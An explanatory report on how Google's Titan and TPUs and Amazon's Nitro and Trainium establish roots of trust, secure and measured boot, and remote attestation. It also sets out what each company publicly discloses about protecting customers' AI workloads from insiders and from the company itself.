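# Roots of trust in cloud companies' own AI chips

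## AI chips made and run by cloud companies, and how a chip proves what it runs

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). These are merchant chips, meaning that Nvidia sells them on the open market, and other firms operate most of the machines that contain them. Google and Amazon buy many GPUs but also design their own accelerators, Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Both are hyperscalers, companies that run very large clouds, and they rent their own accelerators to customers from their data centres.

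A customer who trains a model on a rented TPU never sees the machine. Whatever the customer learns about the software running beneath its own, or about who could read its data, comes from the company that designed the chip, operates it and built the security system around it. Google's system centres on a security chip named Titan, and Amazon's on a family of hardware and software named Nitro. Any check on such a machine tends to rest ultimately on the company's own assurances. How far those assurances can be trusted, and by whom, depends on a few mechanisms that are older than AI chips and fairly simple individually.

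### TPUs and Trainium in late 2026

A TPU is a circuit for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network. Numbers flow through a grid of thousands of small arithmetic units, each passing its result to the next, so the chip rarely needs to access memory. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists two generations as generally available, Trillium and the newer Ironwood, which Google links in pods of 9,216 chips. It lists all four eighth-generation systems as coming soon, including the TPU 8tx, which Google intends for governments and regulated firms that want "secure and confidential inference" (inference means running a trained model). Google's Gemini models, Search and Maps run on TPUs, as do workloads from outside customers such as the trading firm Citadel Securities and the driverless-car company Nuro.

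Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, some 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia GPU that analysts use as a unit. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI converts chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and it warns that memory and software can make the same nominal power more useful on one chip than on another. By that measure, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs.

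Trainium chips are harder to count because Amazon's public figures combine them with other products. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). At that pace it would install about 2.25 million a year, but the figure isn't split between Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. The head of Amazon's cloud, Matt Garman, plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026). Subtracting a year's share of those GPUs from the annual total would leave room for perhaps a million Trainium chips a year, but this is a guess because the two figures cover different periods. *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial report, puts Amazon's business in its own chips of all kinds at more than $25 billion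 a year. On December 1, 2026, Amazon previewed Trainium3SR, which pairs the current generation, Trainium3, with a memory-heavy chip for faster inference. It expects to launch Trainium4 in 2027 (Dotson, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, 2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a very important customer for both companies. According to Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, it serves users from Trainium2 and Trainium3 and also uses them in reinforcement learning, to generate the attempts from which a model learns. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing disclosed $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, ties roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments to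 TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the most valuable model weights in existence are therefore on servers whose lowest layers of software belong to another company.

The arrangement in which Google or Amazon holds every role is still the simplest to start from, but it is no longer the only one. Google now sells TPUs for customers' own sites (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*), and Amazon plans to sell Trainium directly from late 2027 (TechSpot, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*).

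### From a hash to an attestation

A server might start in three stages. A small program in read-only memory (ROM) runs first and loads a bootloader, which then loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. *RFC 9334*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues on how machines prove their state to one another, uses the same stages as its example. The remote owner of some confidential data wants to know whether this server started the software it should have.

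The basic tool is the hash, a short number computed from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same value, and finding two inputs that share a value should be infeasible. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a kernel of many megabytes.

A digital signature links a person or company to a file's hash. The signer has a pair of keys, computes the signature from the hash with the secret key, and publishes the other key so that anyone can check the signature. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key approved exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are harmless. Firmware is the low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system, and the holder of the firmware signing key decides which firmware a chip will accept.

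The bootloader can check the kernel and the ROM can check the bootloader, but nothing runs before the ROM to check it. The ROM is therefore this server's root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour every later check assumes. Birkholz and colleagues describe roots of trust as the parts that somebody must vouch for because the machine generates no evidence about them. In a large data centre, a separate security chip often serves as the root of trust.

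*Secure boot* is a start-up process in which each stage runs only if its signature is valid. The ROM contains a public key and checks the bootloader's signature with it; the bootloader does the same for the kernel. If a check fails, the server stops. This keeps out software that the key's holder never signed, but it gives a remote data owner no evidence to check. An old kernel with a known security hole will also pass if its signature is valid and nobody has blocked that version.

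*Measured boot* keeps a record. Before each stage starts, the previous one computes its hash and adds it to a platform configuration register (PCR), a register that holds the accumulated hash of the boot measurements. Write H for the hash function, R₀ for the register's starting value of all zeros, and ‖ for joining two values end to end. Then

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(bootloader))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(kernel))

Software can add to the register but cannot set it directly, and only a restart clears it. A malicious kernel's hash is already in R₂ when the kernel starts running. To restore the value a legitimate kernel would have produced, it would have to find an input that hashes to a number fixed in advance. Measured boot does not block malicious software by itself, so many machines use it together with secure boot.

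An *attestation* is a signed statement about a machine's identity and the software it has loaded, which lets an outside party check the record. The checking party sends the server a fresh random number. The server's security chip signs R₂ and that number with a key that never leaves the chip and that the manufacturer has certified. The checking party then checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent (otherwise the server could replay an old report), and compares R₂ with the measurement it expects, called the reference value.

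Suppose someone wants this server to run a kernel that copies customers' data. If the kernel is unsigned, secure boot halts the machine. An old signed kernel with an exploitable flaw may start, but R₂ won't match the reference value, so the check fails. But if the person holds the firmware signing key and can edit the list of reference values, the server starts the new kernel, reports it accurately, and passes every check.

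Even a genuine pass covers only what the machine loaded, so R₂ stays the same if an attacker uses a bug to break into the running kernel. A pass also shows only that the machine matches expectations, which is why Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

The same machinery can cover only part of a server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. A customer who obtains an attestation from a TEE wants to check the contents of that area and the hardware around it, and hopes not to have to trust the operator's other software.

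### Who holds which role

RFC 9334 is an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It defines a vocabulary but not message formats. The server in the example is the *attester*, because it produces the evidence. The *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's attestation key and for the parts that measurements don't cover. The *reference-value provider* supplies the expected measurements. The *verifier* checks the evidence against them under a policy that someone must write. The *relying party* acts on the verifier's result. It could be a hospital that releases patient records to the server, or a regulator who accepts a company's account of what it ran.

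A relying party can get the verifier's result in two ways. In the passport model, the attester obtains the result from a verifier and shows it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party takes the raw evidence and passes it to a verifier. A sceptic will prefer the background check because it makes choosing the verifier easier, but it works only if the cloud hands over the evidence.

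Three more parties matter in a data centre. The *chip designer* decides what the circuits do. The *firmware signer* holds the firmware signing key. The *data-centre operator* has physical possession of the machine, chooses what it boots and controls the network that carries any evidence out of the building. A cloud customer's devices are always on someone else's premises. Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so an owner may reasonably trust a device on its own premises more than the same device on someone else's.

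An accelerator complicates matters because it sits in a host, a server with an ordinary processor that feeds it data and instructions. RFC 9334 calls such an assembly a composite device and gives the example of a large router with many slots. Each slot produces evidence about itself, and a main slot collects all the evidence and sends it on. Assessing the whole device requires assessing every part, which for AI chips includes both the host and the accelerator. The table below lists the usual holders of each role and splits some entries between the two.

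| Role | Nvidia GPU rented from a cloud | TPU or Trainium chip in its maker's own cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia for the GPU; the cloud or its suppliers for the host | Google, with Broadcom; Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip |
| Firmware signer | Nvidia for the GPU; the cloud or its suppliers for the host | Google or Amazon |
| Data-centre operator | The cloud | Google or Amazon |
| Attester | The GPU, and the host under the cloud's control | Host and accelerator, both under Google's or Amazon's control |
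| Endorser | Nvidia for the GPU; the processor's maker or the cloud for the host | Google or Amazon |
| Reference-value provider | Nvidia for GPU firmware; the cloud for much of the host's software | Google or Amazon |
| Verifier | Nvidia, the cloud or the customer | Google or Amazon, unless it gives customers evidence they can check themselves |
| Relying party | The customer or a regulator | The customer or a regulator; in internal checks, Google or Amazon itself |

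The GPU column shows less separation than one might expect. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can sign reports about their own firmware with a key that Nvidia certifies, and a cloud cannot easily forge those reports. But the customer's data usually passes through the host on its way to the GPU, and the cloud runs the host. Amazon advertises its role here. Haranas reports that Garman named Nitro's extra security as a reason to run Nvidia workloads on Amazon's cloud. Unless the host has its own TEE that the customer can check, the customer can learn little from even a flawless GPU report about who can read the data. The narrower benefit of a merchant chip is that a cloud would need Nvidia's help, or a break in Nvidia's hardware, to falsify the GPU's part of the evidence.

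In the other column, no second company's help would be needed. Epoch AI describes Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip as partners in making the chips, but helping with the design does not give them a signing key. The entries for Google rest partly on inference. A Google document last updated in May 2024 describes how the company endorses its Titan chips, sets the policy for what each server may boot and checks the outcome, but it covers servers equipped with Titan and does not mention TPUs.

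### A rogue employee and the firm as a whole

Asking whether a customer can trust the cloud raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether Google or Amazon can protect customers from a rogue employee, and the second is whether the company can prove anything to an outsider who does not trust it at all.

Measurement and attestation work well against a rogue employee. Suppose a technician installs an altered kernel on one server to copy a customer's model. In Google's scheme, each server needs a credential to talk to the rest of the fleet, and Titan decrypts the credential only if the boot measurements match Google's policy. The altered server cannot join, so it receives no jobs and no customer data. To succeed, the technician would also have to change the policy or get the kernel signed, which would require accomplices if the company gives those powers to different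 people. Amazon makes a similar claim for Nitro, which it built for "zero operator access", in Dotson's words, so that even Amazon's employees cannot reach customers' data. If the engineering is sound, these defences are very useful to a customer who believes that the company as a whole means well, because dishonest staff and stolen passwords are ordinary dangers.

These checks do not constrain the company itself. Google as a whole could sign a kernel that copies memory, add its hash to the reference values and send it only to one customer's servers, and every check would pass. It could also certify an attestation key that exists only in software and use it to sign any measurements it liked. The checks detect departures from the company's intentions, and the scheme is designed to convince Google. This reading fits Google's own document, in which unique keys let Google trust only the Titan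 chips it expects to find in its data centres.

Some threats fall between the two. A verifier may be unable to distinguish the company from a thief who has stolen its firmware signing key. If a government orders the company to make a secret change, the whole company becomes the insider, even if its staff are honest.

RFC 9334 also lets a cautious relying party require the verifier to attest to its own software before trusting its results. This helps if the verifier is a separate organisation with separately endorsed hardware, but if the company that endorses the chip also endorses the verifier's machine, the relying party still depends on that company's word. To avoid this, someone else must hold at least one of the roles, or the company's choices must become visible. A transparency log, which is a published, append-only list of software hashes, makes secret changes detectable, but only if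 verifiers reject unlisted software and someone reads the list. Regulators face the hardest version of the problem because they may have to doubt both the cloud company and its customer at once.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Company documents describe what Google and Amazon intend their systems to do. Outsiders can check published designs for mistakes in a root of trust, but the designs don't show that a given server contains it. An attestation comes from a particular machine at a particular time, and is only as reliable as the keys and reference values behind it. Outside auditors usually have access that the company has granted, while independent researchers often have none. Deployments in other firms' data centres give people other than the maker physical access to the hardware. Policy analysts assess what a government could safely build on this evidence, and take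 most of their facts from the other kinds.

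## What Google discloses about Titan and the security of TPUs

Google has written publicly about Titan since 2017, and most of what outsiders know about how its servers start comes from its own engineers. They have described the servers and Titan in detail but have said much less about TPUs.

### From power-on to the first instruction

When an ordinary server powers on, its processor loads boot firmware from a flash chip on the motherboard. The flash is rewritable so that the operator can fix bugs, but this also lets an attacker hide malicious firmware there. Such firmware runs before the operating system, can change whatever loads after it, and survives a reinstallation of the operating system. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017), a paper from Google, calls the goal of preventing this "first-instruction integrity", where the first instruction means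 the first data that a machine loads from rewritable storage.

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores measurements and keys. A TPM is usually outside the boot path, so the machine can start without it, and malicious firmware can run without using it until the machine needs a key stored in it. Google instead put Titan in the boot path, on the SPI bus, the serial connection between the flash and the processor, where it can read every byte of boot firmware. Titan also connects to the board's power and reset circuits, so it can stop the machine at any time.

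Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) gives the order of events on a machine with Titan:

1. Titan holds the main processor in reset, a state in which it executes nothing, and runs its own boot ROM. The factory fixes this code in the silicon.
2. Titan tests all of its own memory, including the ROM, for tampering.
3. The boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's firmware, feeds the firmware's identity into the derivation of the chip's keys, and loads the firmware.
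4. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the contents of the main processor's boot flash. The processor cannot read the flash until this check succeeds.
5. Titan releases the processor from reset, and the processor starts.
6. The boot firmware loads further software. It can measure each piece and send the measurements to Titan.

The signature checks make this a secure boot, and the measurements also make it a measured boot. The security of both depends on Titan's ROM and the circuits around it. Google can replace faulty Titan firmware, but it can fix a faulty ROM only by replacing the chip. Google says it designed the chip's logic in-house to reduce the chances of a hardware backdoor (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017, *Titan in depth*). That gives Google a good reason to trust Titan, but it doesn't help a customer who worries about a backdoor from Google.

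SPI was not designed for a chip in the middle of the bus, so Google has to run the bus more slowly to give Titan time to inspect the data. To keep restarts fast, Titan can write and verify a new copy of the firmware while the old one is still in use, which takes about twice the space on the flash. Peripheral cards must answer the host within a fixed time after power-on, and McCune and Altherr found that the margins were tight. They had nevertheless fitted Titan to Google's own network cards by 2017, so the company has long experience of giving a component other than the main processor its own root of trust.

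Titan also enforces revocation, because a signature check alone would accept old firmware with a known security flaw. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024), the company routinely uses Titan to revoke outdated or vulnerable code throughout its fleet, and the chips then block its installation. Revocation also prevents someone from reinstalling a buggy old version by mistake. Titan checks signatures at every update as well as at every start, so an attacker who controls the running operating system still cannot write unauthorised firmware to the flash.

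### An identity from the factory

A signature from a Titan chip is useful only if Google can tell a genuine Titan from an imitation. Google therefore registers each chip at the plant of the contractor that packages and tests it. An automated line carries the chip into a secure, unstaffed room, where another Titan chip, called a Scribe, sends it provisioning firmware. The new chip checks the firmware against a public key in its ROM, then generates a random secret and permanently records it in fuses. It derives all its later keys from this secret. The chip never exposes the secret to the Scribe, but sends it a record containing the chip's public key. The Scribe signs the record, and Google stores it in a registry.

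The Scribe holds its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so a thief who carried a Scribe out of the room would not get the key. Each time it starts, the Scribe has to fetch an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and no other Scribe can decrypt that copy. Several people must act together to register a new Scribe.

When a server joins Google's network, Google's systems look up the public key of its Titan chip in the registry. This lookup exposes a counterfeit chip swapped in at the plant or during shipping. A dishonest plant worker also has no opportunity to copy a chip's secret. But Google owns the registry, and Google Cloud describes no equivalent lookup for customers.

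### Credentials that only a good boot can unlock

Google uses these identities when it issues each server the credential it needs to join the fleet. The credential consists of a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check one another's certificates before they exchange traffic.

Google ties the credential to the software the machine boots. When the company's automation system updates a machine, it sends the credential system the software versions the machine should run. The credential system requests a sealing key from the machine's Titan, which will use the key only if the boot measurements match those versions. The credential system then compares the conditions attached to the key with the intended versions. If they match, it issues a credential, encrypts it with the sealing key and leaves the encrypted copy on the machine's disk for Titan to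 decrypt at later starts.

A machine that can use its credential has therefore started the software Google intended. Google calls this implicit attestation. Other machines don't have to request or check its measurements, because an ordinary encrypted connection already provides that evidence.

Suppose researchers find a security flaw in kernel A. Google writes kernel B, issues every machine a new credential that it can unlock only by booting kernel B, and revokes the old credentials. A machine that missed the update, or that an attacker has rolled back to kernel A, is excluded from the fleet until it boots kernel B.

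Titan's own firmware needs further protection, because the flaw may be in the code that enforces the condition. The chip's hardware therefore derives a separate key for each firmware version. Version 7 of the firmware can obtain the keys for versions up to 7 but not the key for version 8. Google does not specify the construction, but a chain of hashes would have this property. Let K₈ be the newest key and let each older key be the hash of the next, so that K₇ = H(K₈) and K₆ = H(K₇). Firmware that has K₇ can compute K₆, but would have to reverse the hash function to find K₈. If version 7 has a serious flaw, Google releases version 8 and seals new credentials under K₈. A chip still running version 7 cannot open them, even if an attacker has full control of its firmware.

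With implicit attestation, a working credential shows only that some machine once unlocked it, so an attacker who copies the credential after Titan decrypts it could present it from elsewhere. Google's threat model includes an attacker who does this by tapping the bus between the processor and the security chip. To prevent this, Google proposes moving a root of trust into the processor's package, where there is no exposed bus to tap.

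Google also checks measurements explicitly. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) covers machines with several roots of trust, for example one for the main processor and another for a network card. A host with four TPUs would pose the same problem, although Google does not use it as an example. Before giving a machine any work, Google's job scheduler requests an attestation from each root of trust and compares the measurements with a policy for that particular machine. For each root of trust, the policy specifies:

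- the certificate that validates its signatures;
- its unique hardware identity and its location in the machine;
- the firmware version it should be running;
- the expected measurement of every boot stage it reports.

Google signs the policy and stores it on the machine that the scheduler is about to check. An attacker on that machine cannot alter the policy without invalidating the signature, and a serial number lets Google revoke an outdated policy that an attacker might try to reuse. Storing the policy on the machine also lets the scheduler keep working when a central database is down.

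If the check fails, the machine receives no customer jobs, and an automated system tries to reinstall its software. Most failures come from bugs in Google's own software releases, not from attackers, and a release stops automatically when failures start to rise. Google therefore has an everyday commercial reason to keep the system working, which makes its description more believable than a description of a defence that only a rare attack would test.

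Google sets the policy in both schemes. Its control plane, the internal systems that manage the fleet, decides what each machine should contain and signs that policy, which Google's scheduler or credential system then applies. Google describes no step at which a customer sees the policy or receives the result of the check. A customer whose job is running can infer that the machine passed a check, if Google's account is accurate for that machine, but cannot infer which software the policy allowed. Google Cloud warns that software attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software, which in this case is also Google's.

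### The Titanium architecture and its list of threats

Titan and Caliptra are both parts of a larger design named Titanium. Caliptra is a root of trust that goes inside the package of a larger chip and measures and reports that chip's firmware. Its design is public, as is that of OpenTitan, an open-source project that Google links to Titan. Titanium offload processors take over storage and network tasks from a server's main processor, and encrypt data before it is stored or sent. Google's custom motherboards have only the connectors they need, and carry backup firmware for recovering a damaged machine. The enclaves, which Google sells as Confidential Computing, are TEEs for customers' virtual machines (VMs), the simulated computers that a cloud rents out. Google also divides its internal services by region, so an attacker who steals one credential needs several more to get further.

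Google uses both Titan and Caliptra because its view of what is safe has changed. In 2017 its engineers presented Titan's position on the SPI bus as the chip's main advantage. By 2024 Google Cloud was warning that an attacker can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with that bus. The company now treats the silicon package as the security perimeter and distrusts every wire, connector and circuit board outside it.

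Google sorts the threats to its servers into three groups: rogue insiders with physical access, rogue insiders with logical access (those who can log in or change software), and external attackers who have gained a foothold in its cloud. A technician with a legitimate reason to repair a server could steal a drive, or freeze a memory module so that it keeps its contents long enough to read elsewhere. Google encrypts the drives with keys that the machines never store permanently. It encrypts memory in confidential VMs, and also in ordinary machines at its less secure edge sites. A technician could also plug in a device that reads memory directly, so the motherboards leave out the connectors for it. If a technician swaps the flash chip for one with malicious firmware, Titan reports a measurement that doesn't match the expected one, and the control plane blocks the machine. Google's list of threats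 also includes firmware altered at the manufacturer or in transit.

An insider with logical access might try to push an old, vulnerable firmware version to many machines at once, but Titan's revocation prevents this. Savagaonkar and Porter described a further defence against such insiders, in which Titan can sign audit logs together with the values of a counter that only goes up, so that even someone with full control of a machine cannot delete or alter an entry unnoticed. External attackers, who Google says range from individuals to nation states, might break out of a VM, or rent a whole physical server and plant something for the next tenant. Google restarts these rented servers between customers and confirms their measurements.

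Google as an organisation is not on the list. Google Cloud comes closest to including it when it describes the enclaves as isolated from Google's administrative access, and when it requires several people to approve administrative actions so that no single account can do serious harm. Both measures are aimed at mistakes and staff who act against the company's wishes, and neither would stop a change that the company itself approves.

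*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, argues that some gap of this kind is unavoidable. To run at practical speeds, AI hardware has to work on unencrypted data, so whoever designs and builds it could always add a hidden channel to extract that data. The reviewers judged that the system they examined protects users well from malicious insiders, but not from a decision by Google "as a whole organization".

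Involving a second company is a partial remedy. McCune and Altherr noted in 2017 that Titan can work alongside Boot Guard, a similar protection built into Intel's processors, and that an insider at only one of the two companies could not get past both. This arrangement is possible in Google servers with Intel processors, but Google has not described a second company playing this role for TPU firmware.

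### What Google says about TPUs

The general documents establish little about TPUs. Google Cloud's description of Titan gives a machine-learning accelerator as an example of what the chip might protect, and its Titanium document names TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra helps to verify. Neither document links a root of trust to a particular TPU generation. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla wrote in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that Google has deployed Titan across its fleet. The fleet presumably includes the host servers that TPUs sit in, but Patil and Lagar-Cavilla don't say whether Titan also checks the TPUs' own firmware.

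Google's clearest statement on TPU security is in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a white paper about a service that runs Gemini models on sensitive data from users' devices. Google says it extended Titanium to TPU hardware for this service, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. It calls the result the Titanium Intelligence Enclave, a hardened TPU platform whose privacy and security properties it describes as "comparable to a typical TEE".

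Google says that only workloads that have passed attestation run on the platform's machines. Nobody can open a shell, the command line an administrator would normally use to run arbitrary programs, even in an emergency. The machines receive working credentials only after Google has checked them against "internal reference values", using factory keys bound to Titan. Google also says that it hardened the machines against physical extraction of data and that the service discards each user's data at the end of the session. The attestation chain extends back to the user's device, with AMD processors at the intermediate steps.

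The hardened TPU platform's protection may be "comparable" to that of those AMD processors, but it works differently. In AMD's TEE, the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host's software cannot read, so even an operator with full control of the host cannot see inside. The processor can also prove what it is running with a signature that traces back to AMD. On the hardened TPU platform, the main protection that Google describes is that administrators lack such control, because the machine runs only approved software that gives them no way in. Both approaches may stop a rogue administrator equally well. But Google decides which software to approve for the TPU, and it has not described any other company's hardware or signature that would constrain that decision.

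Google says that users' data in the service is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". This claim is credible for Google's employees, even for several acting together, since Google says it designed the service to protect against coordinated insiders too. But the claim is too strong for Google as a company, as its own auditors' conclusion shows.

The white paper is also about Google's own service, which customers who rent Trillium or Ironwood chips are not using. Google does not say whether the same hardening applies to rented TPUs. Removing an administrator's access would be harder there, because customers expect to run programs they choose. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that, according to Google's documentation, customers cannot currently attach TPUs to confidential VMs, whereas Google already offers them confidential GPUs. So the nearly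 100 TPU customers that Vahdat (2026) counts in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* do not yet have a standard way to put a rented TPU inside a TEE, although Google intends the forthcoming TPU 8tx to provide one.

Google has disclosed more about the hardware of its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood. In *Ironwood*, a presentation at the Hot Chips conference, Google engineers Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) described confidential computing as a key requirement for internal and cloud customers. The chip has an integrated root-of-trust controller, with hardware support for secure boot and for secure testing and debugging. It also supports two features of PCIe, the standard connection between a host and its accelerators. Data Object Exchange lets the host and device exchange structured messages through a mailbox, and Component Measurement and Authentication uses such messages to let the host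 verify the device's identity and request signed measurements of its firmware. With these features, Google's scheduler could check each TPU separately instead of relying on the host.

Engineers need a way to look inside a faulty chip, and Google Cloud describes silicon debugging as the highest conceivable level of data access in a server. Anyone who can switch on debugging in a running TPU might read a customer's model directly from memory. On chips with Caliptra, Google measures the debug settings and admits a machine to production only if they are as intended. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy don't say whether Ironwood's controller is a version of Caliptra, who can unlock its debug functions, or who holds the keys for its secure boot. In 2017 McCune and Altherr objected that other manufacturers' roots of trust were opaque, which made the real level of protection hard to judge, and on the public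 evidence the same objection now applies to Ironwood.

Google has disclosed even less about the eighth generation. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a long technical article, does not mention a root of trust, secure boot, attestation or memory encryption. Google is unlikely to have removed features that it called a key requirement a year earlier, and an article about performance may have had no room for them. The TPU 8t can now exchange data directly with network cards and storage, bypassing the host's processor and memory. A TEE on the host would not cover data on that route, so the data's safety depends on the TPU, the network card and any encryption between them. Google Cloud had said only that some machine-learning infrastructure uses proprietary mechanisms for such encryption.

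Google encrypts ordinary server memory in confidential VMs partly because a thief can pull out a memory module. A TPU's main memory is in the same package as its processor, inside the perimeter that Google trusts, and is much harder to remove. Google states as a general principle of Titanium that data within the package is encrypted, but it does not say whether this applies to the 192 gigabytes of memory on each Ironwood chip, which would hold a customer's model weights.

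When Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centres in 2026, it wanted independent inspection of the system. The platform the two companies built uses TEEs in Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, with Titan underneath and an open-source software stack on the host. It uses no TPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla do not explain the choice of accelerator, and Apple may have had reasons unrelated to security.

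The table below compares what Google has disclosed about its servers with what it has disclosed about TPUs. The date next to each gap is the date of the document checked.

| Matter | Servers and Titan | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Order of steps and signature checks disclosed. Titan's production source code: not found in public documents (Google Cloud, January 2025) | Hardware support for secure boot on Ironwood. Boot stages and code: not found in public documents (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, August 2025) |
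| Custody of signing keys | Key for Titan's firmware in an offline hardware security module, under the control of several people. Custody of the key for host boot firmware: not found in public documents (Google Cloud, January 2025) | Not found in public documents (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, August 2025; Google, November 2025) |
| Root of trust, by generation | Titan across the fleet | Before Trillium: not found in public documents (Google, November 2025). Trillium: Titanium, with keys bound to Titan, in Private AI Compute. Ironwood: an integrated controller; its relation to Titan or Caliptra not found in public documents (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, August 2025). TPU 8t and 8i: not found in public documents (Gupta and Mugazambi, April 2026) |
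| Memory encryption | In confidential VMs, and in other machines at less secure edge sites | Encryption of the TPU's own memory: not found in public documents (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, August 2025; Google, November 2025; Gupta and Mugazambi, April 2026) |
| Debug access | Caliptra measures and reports debug settings. Who may authorise debugging: not found in public documents (Google Cloud, September 2024) | Hardware support for secure debugging on Ironwood. Who can unlock it: not found in public documents (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, August 2025) |
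| Reference values | Google generates and signs a policy for each machine. The values: not found in public documents (Google Cloud, May 2024) | Google checks machines against internal values and publishes hashes of some application software. Values for TPU firmware: not found in public documents (Google, November 2025) |

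## What Amazon discloses about Nitro and the security of Trainium

Amazon protects each Nitro server with a second computer, whereas Google relies on its small Titan chip. This second computer consists of at least one circuit board with its own processor, memory and firmware. It starts before the rest of the server and controls it from then on. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out these servers through its EC2 service and calls each rented machine an instance. Most instances are VMs, but some are whole physical servers.

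The main public account is *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024), a white paper from February 2024. It describes Nitro servers in some detail, but AWS has published far less about the Trainium chips in those servers.

### The parts of a Nitro server

*The components of the Nitro System*, a chapter of AWS's white paper, divides the system into cards, a security chip and a hypervisor, which is the software that splits one machine into several virtual machines. One of the cards controls the rest of the system.

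- The Nitro Cards handle networking and storage. Whatever an instance sends to the network or writes to a disk goes through a card. The cards encrypt stored data, and recent ones also encrypt traffic between instances. The keys exist in readable form only in the cards' own protected memory.
- The Nitro Controller is the primary card. It manages the other components and their firmware, and it is the server's only link to AWS's control plane.
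- The Nitro Security Chip is on the main board with the processor that runs customers' work. It intercepts every operation on the chips that store the board's firmware, and it can hold the processor in reset.
- The Nitro Hypervisor runs on the main processor. It gives each VM its share of memory and computing time, and it assigns accelerators to VMs.

AWS needs the Security Chip mainly because some customers rent a whole server and run their own operating system directly on the processor, with no hypervisor beneath it. Without the chip, these customers could rewrite the firmware, and their changes could remain when the next tenant uses the server.

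The cards are physically separate from the main board, which helps to contain an attack. If a customer uses a bug in the hypervisor to break out of a VM, they have few tools and no direct route to AWS's network, because the hypervisor has no shell, general-purpose file system or networking software. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor never initiates communication with the Controller, and the Controller never initiates it with the control plane. Each only responds to commands, and the control plane has to request even the logs. Any unprompted message from these components is a sign of a bug or a break-in, and AWS designed its service to raise an alarm when one occurs.

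### The controller starts first

When a Nitro server powers on, the Security Chip holds the main processor in reset while the Controller starts. The Controller's boot ROM measures and verifies the first firmware, stored in flash memory attached to the card. As the start-up continues, the Controller uses a TPM to detect changes.

The firmware for the rest of the server is on an encrypted solid-state drive connected directly to the Controller. If nothing has changed, keys locked in the TPM unlock further keys, which decrypt the data needed for the next steps. Otherwise, the data stays encrypted and AWS immediately takes the server out of service.

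After the Controller boots, it checks the main processor's boot firmware and all other firmware on the board before it signals the Security Chip to release the processor. If customers will share the server, the Controller also supplies the hypervisor to the processor as a read-only boot drive, so the processor has no control over which hypervisor it loads.

A Nitro Controller that fails its measurements cannot finish starting because it cannot decrypt the software it needs, whereas a Google server that fails can still run but cannot join the fleet. Encryption also protects the Nitro firmware if someone steals only the drive.

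In the white paper, the Controller is the root of trust, and the Security Chip extends the Controller's authority to the main board. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a conference presentation by an Amazon engineer, instead calls the Security Chip the root of trust. The white paper is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and makes the Security Chip subordinate to the Controller. A customer has to trust both chips in either case.

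Because no update can fix a bug in the boot ROM, AWS has applied formal methods, which prove properties of code mathematically, to the start of the boot process. The programme entry for Wilson's talk mentions proofs about the early boot firmware and about the part of the Controller that receives commands. AWS says it has proved that no network input can cause a memory error when the Controller reads a message. This is valuable because attackers often use memory errors to break into systems. The proofs protect against AWS's mistakes, but not against anything AWS might choose to put in the firmware.

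### Updates on a running server

AWS can update the critical firmware on the Nitro cards while customers' programs are running. It can also replace the whole hypervisor in place, and says the effect on running instances is almost imperceptible. This helps security because AWS can fix a known flaw without interrupting thousands of customers.

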